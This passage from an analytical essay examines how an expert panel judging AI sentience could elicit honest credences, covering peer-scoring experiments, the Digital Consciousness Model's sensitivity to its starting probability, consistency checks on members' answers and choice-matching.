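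Karger and colleagues tested an individual version with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Some people received a flat fee, some were scored against the real outcome, and some were scored against the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. Scoring people against the superforecasters made them more accurate than paying them a flat fee did, and not significantly less accurate than scoring them against the real outcome. The people scored against superforecasters also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored against the outcome.

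This was the easiest case for the method because participants had good reason to believe that superforecasters would be close to the truth. Nobody has a record of correctly identifying sentient machines. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check them against the true effects.

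If two groups share a bias, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.20, but everyone knows that respectable scientists usually say 0.05. Both groups can report 0.05 and earn the full prize without discussing it. If they do discuss it, they can earn the same prize by agreeing on any other figure.

### What the newest tests add

Lehmann's review covers more than 25 methods, and its May 2025 version includes several new experiments. Atanasov and colleagues found that people forecast unlikely events more accurately when they were scored against a combination of other people's forecasts than when they had no incentive. This scoring worked about as well as scoring them against the outcome. That is encouraging for a panel whose members mostly have low credences, although in this study the researchers could check what happened.

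Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested peer betting, in which people bet on each other's answers, and fully explained the rewards to participants. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to get another clue. Those who bet on each other's answers did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those who bet on the real answer. Unlike most others, their model allows for people who gain from lying, and it predicts that larger rewards make such people more truthful. A panel would still need rewards large enough to compete with what its members could gain from the verdict.

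In another study, a very similar betting method made people no more truthful than a flat fee. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these methods yet, mainly because people don't understand them. A sentience panel should probably pay its members a flat fee for their time and look for other ways to catch misreported credences.

### Computing the verdict from its parts

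A panel could instead never ask its members for the final figure. The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities and others, includes 13 perspectives on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser ideas, such as that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. The model also lists 206 indicators, including whether a system maintains a model of itself and how well it solves visual puzzles.

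Experts on AI systems' abilities gave their credence that each indicator was present. A separate group of 13 consciousness experts rated how plausible each perspective was. The model calculates how far the indicators should raise or lower the probability of consciousness under each perspective, then averages the results, giving more weight to more plausible perspectives.

For 2024 language models, the median results ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 depending on the perspective, and the overall figure was 0.08. In August 2026, The Economist published results from the same model and indicators, with newer data and an added calibration process.

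A member who wanted a figure of 0.40 would have to distort her answers to many narrower questions, some of which her colleagues could check. Distorting only the plausibility ratings would probably change the figure little, since giving all 13 perspectives equal weight also produced 0.08.

The indicators are easier to exploit, because many leave room for judgment. One is whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* acknowledges that an expert's view of machine consciousness may affect her answer. Suppose a weak indicator multiplies the odds of consciousness by 1.2 if present and by 0.88 if absent, which are among the values in the model. If the indicators were independent and a single expert supplied the answers, changing five answers from "absent" to "present" would raise the probability of consciousness from 0.08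 to 0.29. The real model averages several experts' answers and groups related indicators, so one person would have less effect.

The people who build the model may have more power than those who answer its questions. The researchers chose a starting probability of one in six, partly because it made the differences between systems easy to see. Overall, the evidence multiplied the odds of consciousness by about 0.43. Applying that ratio to other starting probabilities gives these approximate results:

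| Starting probability | Result for 2024 language models |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 1/6 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 |

For this reason, the researchers don't claim that these language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They put more trust in the direction of the evidence and in comparisons between systems. They also can't test their model against known cases of machine consciousness, so they checked whether it gave sensible results for more familiar systems. It gave a probability of consciousness of 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

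A panel with a threshold of 0.10 could therefore reach either verdict from the same answers. If the panel used such a model, the convener would have to fix the starting probability and each indicator's weight before anyone saw the answers. She could also publish the result for several starting probabilities.

### Comparing the parts with the stated credence

A panel could still ask for each member's overall credence and compare it with the figure her other answers imply. Suppose a member gives computational theories a weight of 0.2. She thinks the system has a 0.3 chance of being sentient if one of them is right and a 0.01 chance otherwise. Her answers imply

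$$0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.01=0.068$$

If she reports 0.40, the panel can ask her to explain the difference. There may be an innocent explanation. Her favourite theory may be missing from the form, or, like Beth, she may have let her views on precautions affect the figure.

A careful liar would make her answers consistent. She could report 0.40 overall if she gave computational theories a weight of 0.65 and put the probability of sentience at 0.61 if one of them is right. The convener can make this harder by asking for the weights before revealing which system the panel will judge, and by applying the same weights to other systems. In the Digital Consciousness Model, chickens got some of their lowest results under the two perspectives most favourable to language models. A member who exaggerated her support for those perspectives to help a chatbot might therefore have to accept an implausibly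 low figure for chickens.

Written reasons allow colleagues to check a member's facts. She should say which evidence mattered most, how much it changed her credence and what would change it again. If she says a chatbot can accurately report its internal states, colleagues can look up the experiment she is relying on. But a dishonest expert who knows the literature may write more persuasively than an honest colleague who is less sure of herself. Written reasons are therefore better at exposing careless members than determined partisans.

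### Scoring related questions that will resolve

Nobody can score a credence in sentience, but a panel can score forecasts on related questions. It could ask whether an independent laboratory will reproduce a developer's finding about introspection within a year, or whether a chatbot will still claim to have feelings after the developer changes its instructions. These questions will have answers, so the quadratic rule works on them as long as members have no stake in the answers and can't influence them.

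If members revise these forecasts, paying them for how much they improve on the public forecast can give them a reason to withhold information. Ban and colleagues give an example in which an expert paid this way earns more by hiding what he knows in the first round, because revealing it would give the public a good chance of working out the answer before he can announce it. Scoring every forecast directly against the outcome removes this reason to wait.

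In a method called choice-matching, each panel member answers a question that nobody can check and also makes a forecast that can be checked. She is paid partly for the accuracy of her own forecast and partly for the accuracy of forecasts by members who chose the same answer. If she expects people who share her opinion on sentience to forecast best, she has an incentive to answer honestly, because her answer will group her with them.

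Choice-matching only works if people's answers to the main question and the side question are correlated. Researchers in Warsaw used it to find out how much residents would pay for solar panels, with a side question about donating to reforestation. In a separate survey, only 54% of people thought that someone willing to pay more for solar panels would also donate more to reforestation, and 25% thought the opposite. On a sentience panel, someone who thinks computation is enough for consciousness and someone who thinks only living things can be conscious might make the same forecast about a chatbot's behaviour, in which case choice-matching would give neither a reason to be honest about sentience.

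Scoring members on related questions shows who understands the systems and prepares carefully, but not who is honest about sentience. A member could forecast every experiment truthfully, build an excellent record and lie only about her credence in sentience. If the panel gave its most accurate forecasters more weight, that false credence would count for more.
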